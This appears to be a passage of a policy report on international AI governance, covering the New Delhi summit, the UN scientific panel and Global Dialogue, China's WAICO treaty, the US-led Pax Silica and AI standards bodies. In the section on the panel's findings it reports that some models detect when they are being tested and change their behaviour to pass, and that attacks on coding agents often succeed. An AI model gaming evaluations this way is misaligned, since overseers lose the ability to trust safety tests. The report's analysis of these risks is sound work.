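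The commercial explanation has a similar problem with timing. The United States already wanted to export its AI in February 2025, when Vance called it the "partner of choice", and it still refused to sign. Over the following year, however, the administration built an export programme with financing behind it. New Delhi was also a better place to promote the programme, because many of the governments there wanted affordable AI, and a declaration about spreading AI widely helped an American seller more than one about governing it.

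There is little sign that American officials considered signing the declaration important for sales. The White House's summary of the summit describes the export programmes in detail but does not mention the declaration. Commercial interest therefore explains the size of the American effort in New Delhi better than it explains the endorsement. It may still have contributed indirectly to the endorsement, because a delegation trying to win customers has a reason not to stand apart from nearly 90 governments.

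The most likely explanation is that the new text removed the American objections, and that India's wishes and the export campaign then gave the administration enough reason to sign. Only the change in the text seems necessary, since the other two conditions already existed in some form in Paris. This is an inference from two summits, and there is no published record of the American deliberations.

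Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, which could be a better test of whether a text's wording determines if the United States signs. If the United States signs a text that again refers to the UN and human rights, the wording mattered less than the New Delhi case suggests. A refusal would strengthen the case that the wording was decisive, particularly if the United States were also promoting its exports there.

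## The United Nations scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The New Delhi declaration did not mention the United Nations, although the UN had already set up its scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI. The panel's 40 experts assess evidence on what AI can do and what harm it causes, and every member state may speak at the Dialogue. Neither body can make rules. China has supported both from the start. The United States agreed to create them under President Biden but, under President Trump, voted against appointing the panel's members.

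| Decision of the General Assembly | Who led it | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | United States | Consensus | Led | Co-sponsored |
| Resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | China | Consensus | Co-sponsored | Led |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia | Consensus | Accepted | Accepted |
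| Resolution 79/325 on the panel and Dialogue, August 2025 | Spain and Costa Rica | Consensus | Did not block | Supported |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | UN Secretary-General | 117 to 2 | Against | For |

### Two resolutions in 2024

The United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed on 21 March 2024. Its subject was "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, and it encouraged governments to support ways of finding, testing and reducing risks before developers release a system. China led a second resolution, which passed on 1 July, on capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, data, computing power or institutions to use and govern AI. According to *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls for nations to bridge ‘intelligence gap’*, the Chinese text called for equal opportunities for developing countries to benefit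 from AI and an open and non-discriminatory business environment.

Press reports from March 2024 listed China among more than 120 co-sponsors of the American resolution, and the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors of the Chinese one. The American resolution called for help to developing countries too, so the two texts overlapped more than their titles suggest.

Co-sponsoring a non-binding text required little of a government. The United States supported a call for non-discriminatory business while it was barring sales of advanced chips to China. China endorsed testing before release only two months before it declined to join the ministers' statement at Seoul, which is further evidence that it objected there to who would organise the testing. But China might also have endorsed testing because nobody at the United Nations was going to organise any.

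### How diplomats designed the panel

In late 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres appointed some 38 experts to advise on AI, and their interim report argued for a central UN role. Diplomats then began drafting the Global Digital Compact, the UN's agreement on digital cooperation. Devex quotes an April 2024 draft that recognised "the central role of the UN in supporting AI governance", and reports that the Biden administration circulated a paper resisting such a role. American reluctance about the UN's role therefore predates Trump, although the Biden administration accepted the finished Compact in September 2024, including its commitment to set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue.

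The Compact left the details open. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that Spain and Costa Rica led many months of talks on them, and that one of the main disputes was over who would pick the panel. Many governments, especially in developing countries, insisted that states should shape its membership, while many Western governments wanted an independent process that chose experts on merit.

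Resolution 79/325, which the Assembly approved in August 2025, gave each camp part of what it wanted. The Secretary-General issues an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly then appoints them to serve on the panel in a personal capacity. No more than two may have the same nationality. More than 2,600 people applied, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), and independent reviewers helped choose among them. The panel includes two Chinese experts, the most allowed, according to United Nations in China.

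States agreed more easily on excluding military AI. The new resolution covered only civilian systems, as both 2024 resolutions had. CSIS takes this as a sign that states prefer to discuss military uses in security forums. The exclusion is awkward for a general-purpose technology, because a model that finds software flaws for a hospital can also find them for an army. Guterres later said that the Dialogue was about civilian AI but that the same models and chips had "moved into the battlefields".

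Governments also kept policy advice out of the panel's mandate, so its yearly report should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Dialogue's powers are just as limited. It meets for up to two days a year, alongside other UN conferences in Geneva or New York, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025). Its co-chairs then summarise the discussion, so governments don't have to negotiate a declaration.

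Suppose again that a laboratory finds that its new model can help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The panel could describe the danger in its next report if the evidence were public, but it could not demand the test results or advise governments to block the release. The Dialogue could discuss the case, but no government would have to ask the laboratory anything. Neither body creates a duty to report, which is only the second of the four steps.

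This weakness may explain why the United States let the resolution pass by consensus a month after publishing a plan that criticised such efforts. An objection would only have forced a vote, which the United States would probably have lost.

### The American turn

One item in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The administration complained that many international efforts favoured "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party had growing influence over them. This was an argument for competing inside international bodies. The State Department described its policy in the same way in September, telling NBC News for *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* that the United States would "vigorously advocate" for approaches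 that promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence.

Michael Kratsios went further on 24 September, in his Security Council speech rejecting global governance of AI. He called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation" and offered other countries American technology in place of UN rules, an offer he repeated in New Delhi. According to CSIS, no other country opposed multilateral governance in this way. CSIS concludes that the administration wanted to minimise the role of international bodies, which would go beyond the Action Plan. But that aim is compatible with the Plan, since a government can argue its case in every UN meeting while denying that the UN has authority over AI.

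President Trump's speech to the General Assembly a day earlier fits this reading. He proposed an AI system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons and said that "hopefully, the U.N. can play a constructive role". The administration objected to the UN governing AI but was willing to have the UN help with an AI project that Washington had chosen.

China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, told the Security Council that norms and standards should come from international consensus. He also condemned "high fences around a small yard", a phrase Chinese officials use for American export controls. CSIS argues that China sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win goodwill, especially while the United States is withdrawing. When the UN formally launched the Dialogue the next day, the US government stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part. According to China's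 Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ma said at the launch that the Dialogue and China's own proposed AI organisation should reinforce each other.

The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026. The Associated Press reported that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. China and many American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

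This vote is the closest any state came to defection in the cases so far. In the Compact, the United States committed with other governments to set up the panel, and seventeen months later it voted against appointing the panel's members. However, the Compact did not oblige anyone to approve a particular list of members, and the United States had announced its opposition well in advance. The Trump administration abandoned its predecessor's policy, but it's hard to identify a specific promise it broke.

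### What the panel reported

The panel wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and published it at the start of July 2026, just before the first full session of the Dialogue. Panel members presented the report in Geneva on 6 July, and their remarks appear in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening session.

Several findings bear directly on safety standards. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary of the report, AI agents' capacity to carry out software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio told delegates that no known technique can guarantee that an AI system will follow human instructions or laws. The working group on security cited studies in which attacks on coding agents already in use succeeded up to 84% of the time. Bengio's co-chair, the Philippine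 journalist Maria Ressa, described a frontier model that had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding such flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them.

The panel also found that tests of AI models are becoming less reliable, because models learn the answers to public tests during training and some can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour to pass. The panel's working group on the science of AI said that checking a model's safety currently depends on what developers disclose and on their "goodwill" rather than on rigorous outside audits. A government that wanted to enforce a safety standard would therefore need better tests as well as legal authority.

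Existing governance is fragmented. Chatham House reports that the panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and concentrated at the company level. According to United Nations records of another Geneva session, the panel also found that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in AI governance.

All 40 members had to agree on the text, which made it cautious. They did not predict mass unemployment, for instance, and cited both American evidence that employment had fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, relative to others, and Danish evidence of almost no effect. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Some members come from the AI industry, so the report is harder to dismiss as the work of the industry's critics.

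The report contains no policy recommendations, partly because the mandate did not allow the co-chairs to prescribe policy. Tanner and colleagues write that the co-chairs deliberately declined to make any because advice would politicise the evidence. Ressa told companies that directing them "isn't our mandate". Bengio came closer to giving advice when he said that, in his own opinion, the current path was "seriously dangerous" and governments needed to "wake up".

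### Who came to Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to the co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. All 193 UN members had the right to attend, but about 30 did not send a delegation. Some accounts nevertheless say that all 193 attended. Tanner and colleagues write that all of them "sat at the same table", and Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together.

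A UN official at the opening and *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), both gave a third figure of more than 170 countries. This figure may include countries represented only by companies, universities or campaign groups. The better figure for government participation is 163.

China sent a more senior delegation than the United States. Its minister of industry and information technology, Li Lecheng, attended, according to *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026), a report in the Chinese electronics newspaper 中国电子报. The United States took part at what Tanner and colleagues call the working level, and its speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office that Kratsios heads. Rank is only a rough guide to commitment, since the EU, which strongly supports the Dialogue, also sent an official rather than a politician to speak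 for it.

### What the delegations said

Strickland's speech appears in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the transcript of the second afternoon. She spoke mainly about AI adoption. She said that governments should use AI themselves and help the public to trust it, and that the United States wanted to spread its "full AI stack" through bilateral diplomacy. In the transcript, which breaks off in her final sentence, she did not repeat Kratsios's rejection of global governance or mention the UN or the panel.

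On safety, Strickland argued that voluntary cooperation between companies and government was "the only AI security approach agile enough to meet challenges as they arise", because companies know the state and direction of AI development and government does not. The panel had described the same gap in knowledge a day earlier, but its working group on the science of AI treated the reliance on developers' goodwill as a problem. If governments know too little to write good rules, they may also know too little to tell whether voluntary cooperation is working. Mandatory reporting or outside testing would give them some of the missing information.

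In a session on unequal access to AI, China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the "main channel" of governance and for a focus on capacity-building, according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He also said that digital sovereignty means countries can choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". He was probably criticizing American pressure on other governments to avoid Chinese technology. The remark also appealed to potential customers, because a country that is free to choose may buy from China.

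China also supported the UN's practical projects. Guterres had invited governments to nominate centres for a network that would share training and expertise, and more than 20 did. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) reports that a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai is a founding member. Senegal's minister, who spoke for the network, named Germany, India and Japan among the other participants but did not mention the United States.

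The other AI-producing states that spoke that afternoon were more willing to discuss safety rules. Roberto Viola of the European Commission said that others could draw on the EU's experience with its risk-based law. Germany announced a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. India's minister of state for external affairs said that AI governance must uphold human rights and that the New Delhi summit had reflected this principle. The summit's declaration, however, did not mention human rights. The minister also called the Dialogue "a deciding forum", a description its mandate does not support.

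### What came out of the Dialogue

Guterres asked the delegates for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods for evaluating their risks. In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had proposed something similar, a global framework for evaluating frontier AI, as the first of six results governments could deliver over the first two sessions. It also warned against reducing the first session to two days of scripted national statements.

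Geneva also held thematic sessions and panel discussions, but short national statements filled much of the programme. The co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
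- Governments and companies must protect human rights, and especially children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These are close to what governments had already agreed in 2024. None includes a recommendation to test frontier models, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes.

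*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Annalena Baerbock, the president of the UN General Assembly, describing agreement among 193 states as "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, considered binding global frameworks essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

Smaller technical steps may be easier. Costa Rica proposed that governments achieve a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House suggests this could mean shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible systems for reporting incidents. It expects such work to help mainly countries outside the US-China rivalry.

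The Dialogue's second session will take place in New York in May 2027. Experts convened by Tanner and colleagues in July noted that the Dialogue's current mandate covers no meetings after that one, while the panel's mandate runs for three years. In more than 500 submissions to the UN's consultation, respondents asked for the process to continue.

### Capacity or safety

That consultation ran for six months before Geneva and drew more than 1,500 written submissions. According to ITU, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most of the other groups, which included companies, academics and campaigners, ranked safety first. The results reflect only those who chose to reply, and ITU's summary does not separate the governments of AI-producing states from other governments.

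Governments without a frontier developer rank training, computing power and money above strict testing because the benefits are more immediate. Strict testing would place almost no burden on these countries, but it would also bring little that their citizens could see, and they have no means of making American and Chinese companies comply. Indonesia's minister summed up this view in Geneva as "capacity before compliance". Pakistan's minister asked for shared computing and open models, along with a voice in writing the rules.

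The two aims can support each other. Ressa told ministers that most of their countries cannot yet test or audit AI systems, so money for skills and institutions could eventually give them a real part in safety testing. In the short term, though, the two aims compete for diplomatic attention, and the governments' ranking of them suits both large producers. China can offer training and open models, and the United States can offer its exports, without either having to accept outside checks on its developers.

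### How far China's support goes

China's support for the UN process has been more consistent than any other large producer's opposition or neglect. It led one resolution and co-sponsored the other, voted for the panel and sent a minister to Geneva. But these efforts concern how the UN discusses AI and who gets access to the technology, and they don't require Chinese companies to submit models for international testing or report accidents to foreign governments.

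Some evidence suggests that China would accept more. It endorsed testing in its own 2023 Initiative and in the American resolution, and it regulates its developers at home. allAfrica's *South Africa* quotes Li Xiuquan, an official at a Chinese government research institute, as saying that "security and development must advance in tandem". He cited China's principles for responsible AI, its ethical guidelines and its interim regulations on generative AI services. The government doesn't object in principle to constraints on its companies.

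But these are domestic rules, which China can write, enforce and change without consulting anyone. Chinese statements about the UN emphasize development instead. According to *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Meets with U.N. Under-Secretary-General* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ma told the UN's technology envoy in July 2025 that China supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance and would promote its own resolution on capacity-building. Xiao (2026), a vice dean at Tsinghua University who attended meetings in Geneva, also puts development ahead of the governance of frontier models in *China's vision for global AI governance*, though this is a personal view.

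Jia did not propose duties on developers in his Geneva remarks either. He was speaking in a session on access, so the omission is weaker evidence of China's position than it may seem. China might also accept such duties if other states proposed them through the UN, but nobody has yet put a specific proposal to it there.

On the present record, China supports only process and access, and its principles would make it easy to go no further. In a paper submitted to another UN body two weeks after Geneva, China proposed respect for digital sovereignty as a principle, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026). Jia had used the idea to defend a buyer's freedom to choose, but a government could also use it to keep foreign inspectors out of its laboratories. If states made AI rules by consensus, as China wants, China could block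 any rule it did not want its own developers to follow.

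## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-led Pax Silica

China argues that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, but in 2026 it also founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. The United States, which rejects global governance of AI, leads Pax Silica, a group of governments that cooperate on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Founding a group gives a state more control than hosting a summit, because the founder chooses the subject and usually writes the first draft of the rules. Neither China nor the United States made testing frontier models the main subject of its group.

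### From Li's proposal to a treaty

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation on 26 July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. He warned delegates, many of them from developing countries, of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The Chinese government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan encourages countries to build digital infrastructure and share open-source technology. On safety, it calls for risk assessments, a system for testing models and sharing information about threats. These recommendations do not bind China or anyone else.

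President Xi Jinping promoted the proposal on 1 November at the leaders' meeting of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of Pacific economies that includes the United States. Tanner and colleagues note that the United States skipped that meeting, so Xi could present China as the champion of cooperation without an American reply. No country formally announced it would join until the signing ceremony on 16 July 2026, when representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement.

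The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the organisation as a response to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. Xi's speech the day after the signing suggests that China also wants to oppose American restrictions on AI technology. According to The Business Times' *Waico*, he warned against stretching the concept of national security in AI, which the newspaper took as a criticism of American policy. The two motives are compatible, since a country that has trouble buying American chips may welcome both Chinese technology and Chinese opposition to the restrictions.

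### What the agreement says

The official summary in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) describes the World AI Cooperation Organization as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It is meant to promote cooperation and global governance, and to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

*Интеллектуальное большинство* (Sytnik, 2026), an opinion article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives a fuller account of the agreement, which Russia's foreign ministry has published. Russia is a founding member of WAICO, and Anna Sytnik belongs to a Russian expert council on BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, but she often criticises the agreement. By her account, WAICO is open to any state and deals only with civilian AI. It has two permanent organs, a council and a secretariat. Each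 member has one vote in the council, which seeks consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if it fails to reach one.

The voting rule is a concession by China, which favours decisions by consensus at the UN. In a vote of all 38 states that had signed by August, 26 could pass a decision over China's objection, and China would need 12 allies to block it.

China has other sources of influence, however. The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai, and the Chinese government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty and receives states' notices of acceptance. Members must consider regional balance when they choose the council's chair and staff the secretariat, but posts don't have to rotate between regions. The organisation can accept voluntary donations from governments, companies and individuals in addition to annual contributions. Sytnik points out that the agreement sets no limit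 on one donor's share and requires no public register of donations. It also creates no permanent body of independent experts, so members without their own specialists may have to rely on the secretariat or on China for technical advice.

The organisation could affect safety mainly through technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, lists harmonising these standards, making systems interoperable and supporting open-source AI among the new organisation's main functions. Mail.ru News (2026) quotes Kazakhstan's draft decision to join, which also mentions common approaches to standards and "safe development".

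None of these accounts describes a duty to test models, admit outside evaluators or report accidents. If a laboratory in Shanghai found that its new model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, no provision described in these sources would require China to inform the other members. The council could discuss the case if it learned of it, and might one day agree on a testing standard. WAICO's legal form puts it on the fourth step of the scale, but its known safety commitments resemble those of the first.

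China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, Beijing Daily reported, making China the first country to ratify it. Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru dates both the Russian decree and the agreement's entry into force to 26 November, so it isn't clear that the treaty itself was in force by then.

### Who joined and who stayed out

Besides Russia and Belarus, the first 29 signatories included Serbia, three Latin American states (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela), ten countries in Africa and twelve in Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The Asian signatories included Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica,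 Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was referring to 38 founding members.

No G7 country or EU member has signed. By Sytnik's count, seven of the eleven BRICS countries have, including Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, so the organisation's members are not all adversaries of the United States. India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not sign. When the BRICS leaders met in Delhi in September, their declaration welcomed China's annual AI conference but did not mention WAICO. Sytnik attributes India's decision not to join to its own ambition to speak for developing countries, which it had pursued at the New Delhi summit. She thinks India might join if members gain real influence over decisions.

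China is still trying to recruit non-members. According to Zerkalo.az (2026), which cites the Brussels outlet Rapporteur, China invited the European Commission to join, and the Commission informed national experts of the offer in October. Sytnik also reports that Singapore was considering an invitation and that Bangladesh had chosen observer status.

WAICO's membership limits what any safety standard it sets could achieve. If only the United States and China have companies that develop frontier models, as the stricter counts suggest, China is the only WAICO member with such companies. A strict standard would therefore constrain Chinese developers and hardly any others. China has little reason to propose one unless the United States accepts something similar.

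### Pax Silica and the export programme

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. The signatories encouraged partnership on the "strategic stacks" of the technology supply chain, meaning the layers from raw materials to finished AI systems. Japan, Australia and South Korea are members. Ten more partners joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. This brought the total to 24.

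Pax Silica has fewer members than WAICO but far more of the chip industry. The Netherlands and South Korea are members, and Taiwan backs its principles. Together they could do much to determine who can build advanced AI, but they have not agreed on safety requirements for building it.

At the same summit, the United States and 34 other governments signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, which Tanner and colleagues describe as a "pro-growth approach to AI". According to the Japanese foreign ministry, as reported in Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*, the statement covers innovation, research, computing infrastructure, energy, critical minerals and related technologies. Neither this list nor Tanner and colleagues' account of the Pax Silica declaration includes a commitment to test models, report accidents or restrict dangerous capabilities.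 Both are summaries and could omit a minor clause, but safety is plainly not the group's purpose. Its members are mainly concerned with whether they can trust a supplier, which is separate from whether a model is safe.

The group's first funded project shows the difference. On 1 July the State Department invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each. The money would help build a platform that records the origin of chips, AI equipment and minerals to speed shipments through customs. A pilot will start in Panama's ports and may later extend to other members. Records of where advanced chips go could also help governments check compliance with a future agreement on AI development, but the State Department designed the platform to speed up trade.

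The American AI Exports Program, which Michael Kratsios promoted in New Delhi, is the commercial side of the same policy. Four US agencies, including the International Development Finance Corporation, are to help finance the exports, according to Brookings. CAISI's work on secure and interoperable standards for AI agents is the part of the American offer closest to a safety standard. But the United States would develop these standards through its own institute, so other countries would mostly encounter them when they bought or connected to American systems.

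### What each group offers and asks

| | WAICO | Pax Silica and the export programme |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Treaty that each state must accept | Non-binding declaration; government support for sales |
| Main subjects | Training, access to AI, common standards | Supply chains, investment, use of American AI |
| Who decides | The council, with one vote per member | The State Department coordinates |
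| Benefits on offer | Training places, AI centres, open models | Investment projects, finance, American chips and models |
| Asked of partners | Annual contributions | Cooperation on supply chains and export controls |
| Safety | A stated aim | No commitment in the published summaries |

China has promised developing countries 5,000 training places, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. A Chinese speaker in July also promised the world high-performance open-source models and a pilot scheme for ethics review, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). Anyone can download an open model, so the models give countries little reason to join WAICO. The training and the centres are probably a stronger attraction.

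Pax Silica suits countries with money, minerals or factories. Kazakhstan's government expected it to bring investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing, but said it was joining WAICO to share good practice and narrow the technology gap. The two groups meet different needs, which helps explain why a government might want to belong to both.

China and the United States have taken on few obligations in the initiatives they founded. China has to contribute to an organisation in which others can outvote it, and the United States has to finance some projects. Neither has promised to let its partners examine its developers' models or guaranteed them access to those models. The United States restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models two weeks before the June summit. Outlook Business' *China Or US?* reports that China has been considering limits on overseas access to some of its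 advanced models.

### Washington's demand for a choice

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both groups. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. In August Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter warning partners that they could lose their place in the American coalition if they also joined a competing one. A US official told Reuters that the message was "you can't have it both ways". According to Outlook Business, the draft does not name China but calls membership of Pax Silica incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

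According to press reports, the letter is addressed to the 35 countries that signed the June statement, but that total includes the United States, so 34 governments would receive it. The State Department would not comment on the leaked draft, and Reuters could not establish when it would be sent. The draft is better evidence of what officials were considering than of what the administration had decided.

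IBTimes UK's *US Tells 35 Allies To Choose Sides* reports that officials argued overlapping membership could weaken shared export controls and technology standards. The export-control concern is reasonable because a government inside both groups could pass equipment or technical knowledge to China. But the United States would be attaching a serious penalty to a declaration it had presented as non-binding. Sytnik notes that the WAICO agreement allows members to join other groups and that the American draft is a political demand, not an established procedure for expulsion. Kazakhstan has therefore broken no formal rule of either group and has not defected by belonging to both.

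### Whether rival groups split standards

Critics fear that rival groups will lead to incompatible rules. WAICO plans to harmonise technical standards among its members, while the United States promotes its own standards through CAISI and exports. If the two groups adopted different tests for whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon, a developer selling to both would have to test twice, or could release a less protected version where the test was easier. Warnings about accidents might also stay within one group, even though a dangerous model could spread to both.

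China has experience spreading its standards without a treaty. Sytnik describes how China proposes new technical committees, signs mutual recognition agreements and writes its national requirements into contracts and aid programmes. The Business Times similarly argues that WAICO can influence how countries use AI without formal authority. Chinese commentators blame Washington for the division. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, cites observers who say the American demand may split supply chains and undermine technical cooperation.

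The argument for the groups starts with the 118 countries that the UN panel found have no meaningful part in AI governance. Most of them have little prospect of joining the G7. In WAICO, Togo and Dominica each have the same vote as China. The UN already gives every state a voice, but as Sytnik observes, it does not distribute chips, cloud computing or rights to use models. A body that offers both a vote and training could help small countries understand the standards they vote on and eventually test models themselves.

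This argument is weaker for Pax Silica, which gave Panama and El Salvador a place in a group on technology supply chains but no evident role in writing safety rules. Even for WAICO, the argument is only partly convincing, because equal votes matter little if China supplies most of the money, expertise and models. Sytnik's own test is whether members come to share resources, influence over standards and rights to what they produce together.

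Neither group appears to have issued a safety standard yet. The American draft letter poses a more immediate risk of division than either group's founding text. If Washington had let states join both groups, countries such as Kazakhstan could have carried technical practices between them. If Washington enforces the letter's demand, the EU would have to refuse China's invitation or risk its place in Pax Silica.

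## Technical standards bodies and the network of government testing institutes

Organisations much older than WAICO and Pax Silica have been writing technical standards for AI since 2018. A technical standard describes an agreed way of doing something, such as measuring a model's accuracy or keeping records of its risks. Three bodies do most of this work:

| Body | Who decides | Example | How the text gains force |
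|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC | National standards organisations, by ballot | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI inside an organisation | Contracts, certificates, adoption as a national standard |
| International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency | Governments and member companies, usually by consensus | F.748.44, on benchmarking foundation models | Contracts, adoption by governments |
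| JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC | European national standards organisations, by ballot | EN 18286, on quality management | A link to the EU's AI Act |

The United States and China both belong to ISO, IEC and the ITU. In 2024, the United States also helped found an international network of government institutes that test advanced models, but China has never joined it.

### How SC 42 makes a standard

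ISO has one member per country. China's member is a government agency, the Standardization Administration of China, according to Clingendael's *China's rise as a standards power*. The American member is ANSI, a private non-profit organisation. In September 2025, SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, had 49 participating members, which must vote on its drafts, and 26 observers, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025*.

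Under ISO's *Stage codes*, members first vote on whether to start a project. A working group then writes a draft, the whole committee comments on it, and ISO sends the revised text to all its members for a 12-week ballot. Under ISO's voting rules, the draft passes if two thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. If all 49 participating members voted and nobody else did, the draft would need 33 votes in favour, and 13 votes against would block it. The United States or China would therefore need 12 allies to stop a draft.

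Members try to settle their disputes before a vote. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) are unanimous unless otherwise noted.

International standards can take years to develop. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, took just over four. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study in April 2020 and approved the project that October (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). ISO and IEC published the standard in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT had changed what most people understood by AI.

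According to ITU, the standard requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for AI, set up a process for handling risks and keep improving it. An auditor can certify that the organisation does this, and a companion standard from July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the auditors. The certificate covers how the company is managed, not what its models can do. A laboratory whose model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon could probably still be certified if it had assessed the danger under its own procedures. Some of SC 42's newer projects are closer to the concerns of the AI summits, covering the reporting of AI incidents, the risks of generative AI and methods for testing AI systems.

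ISO standards are voluntary, but customers can require certification in contracts, as can public agencies in tenders. Philippe Metzger, the head of the IEC, told Stokel-Walker that standards give a company credibility and market access, and make it "more bankable".

### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU connects standards directly to its law. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, and JTC 21 is writing them, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. Once the Commission has approved a standard, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators assume the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless there is evidence otherwise. As with the Code of Practice, a company may use another method if it can show that the method is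 adequate.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers the quality management system that the Act requires from providers of high-risk AI. It went through these steps:

1. JTC 21 submitted the draft for an enquiry, a public consultation and vote, on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*.
2. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, as they announced in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*.
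3. They published it in July. Their members must also give European standards national status, so the British body BSI issued it too, although the UK has left the EU.
4. The Commission reviews such texts against the Act and lists those it accepts in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's entry into force to 14 October 2026.

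The European committee, JTC 21, was late with its standards, which was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI. Adam Leon Smith, a British expert who has edited several SC 42 standards, attributed the delay to the complexity of the subject, the standards organisations' limited resources, and the need to find consensus in an unusually large and diverse group. He also cited requirements in the AI Act that existing international work did not cover.

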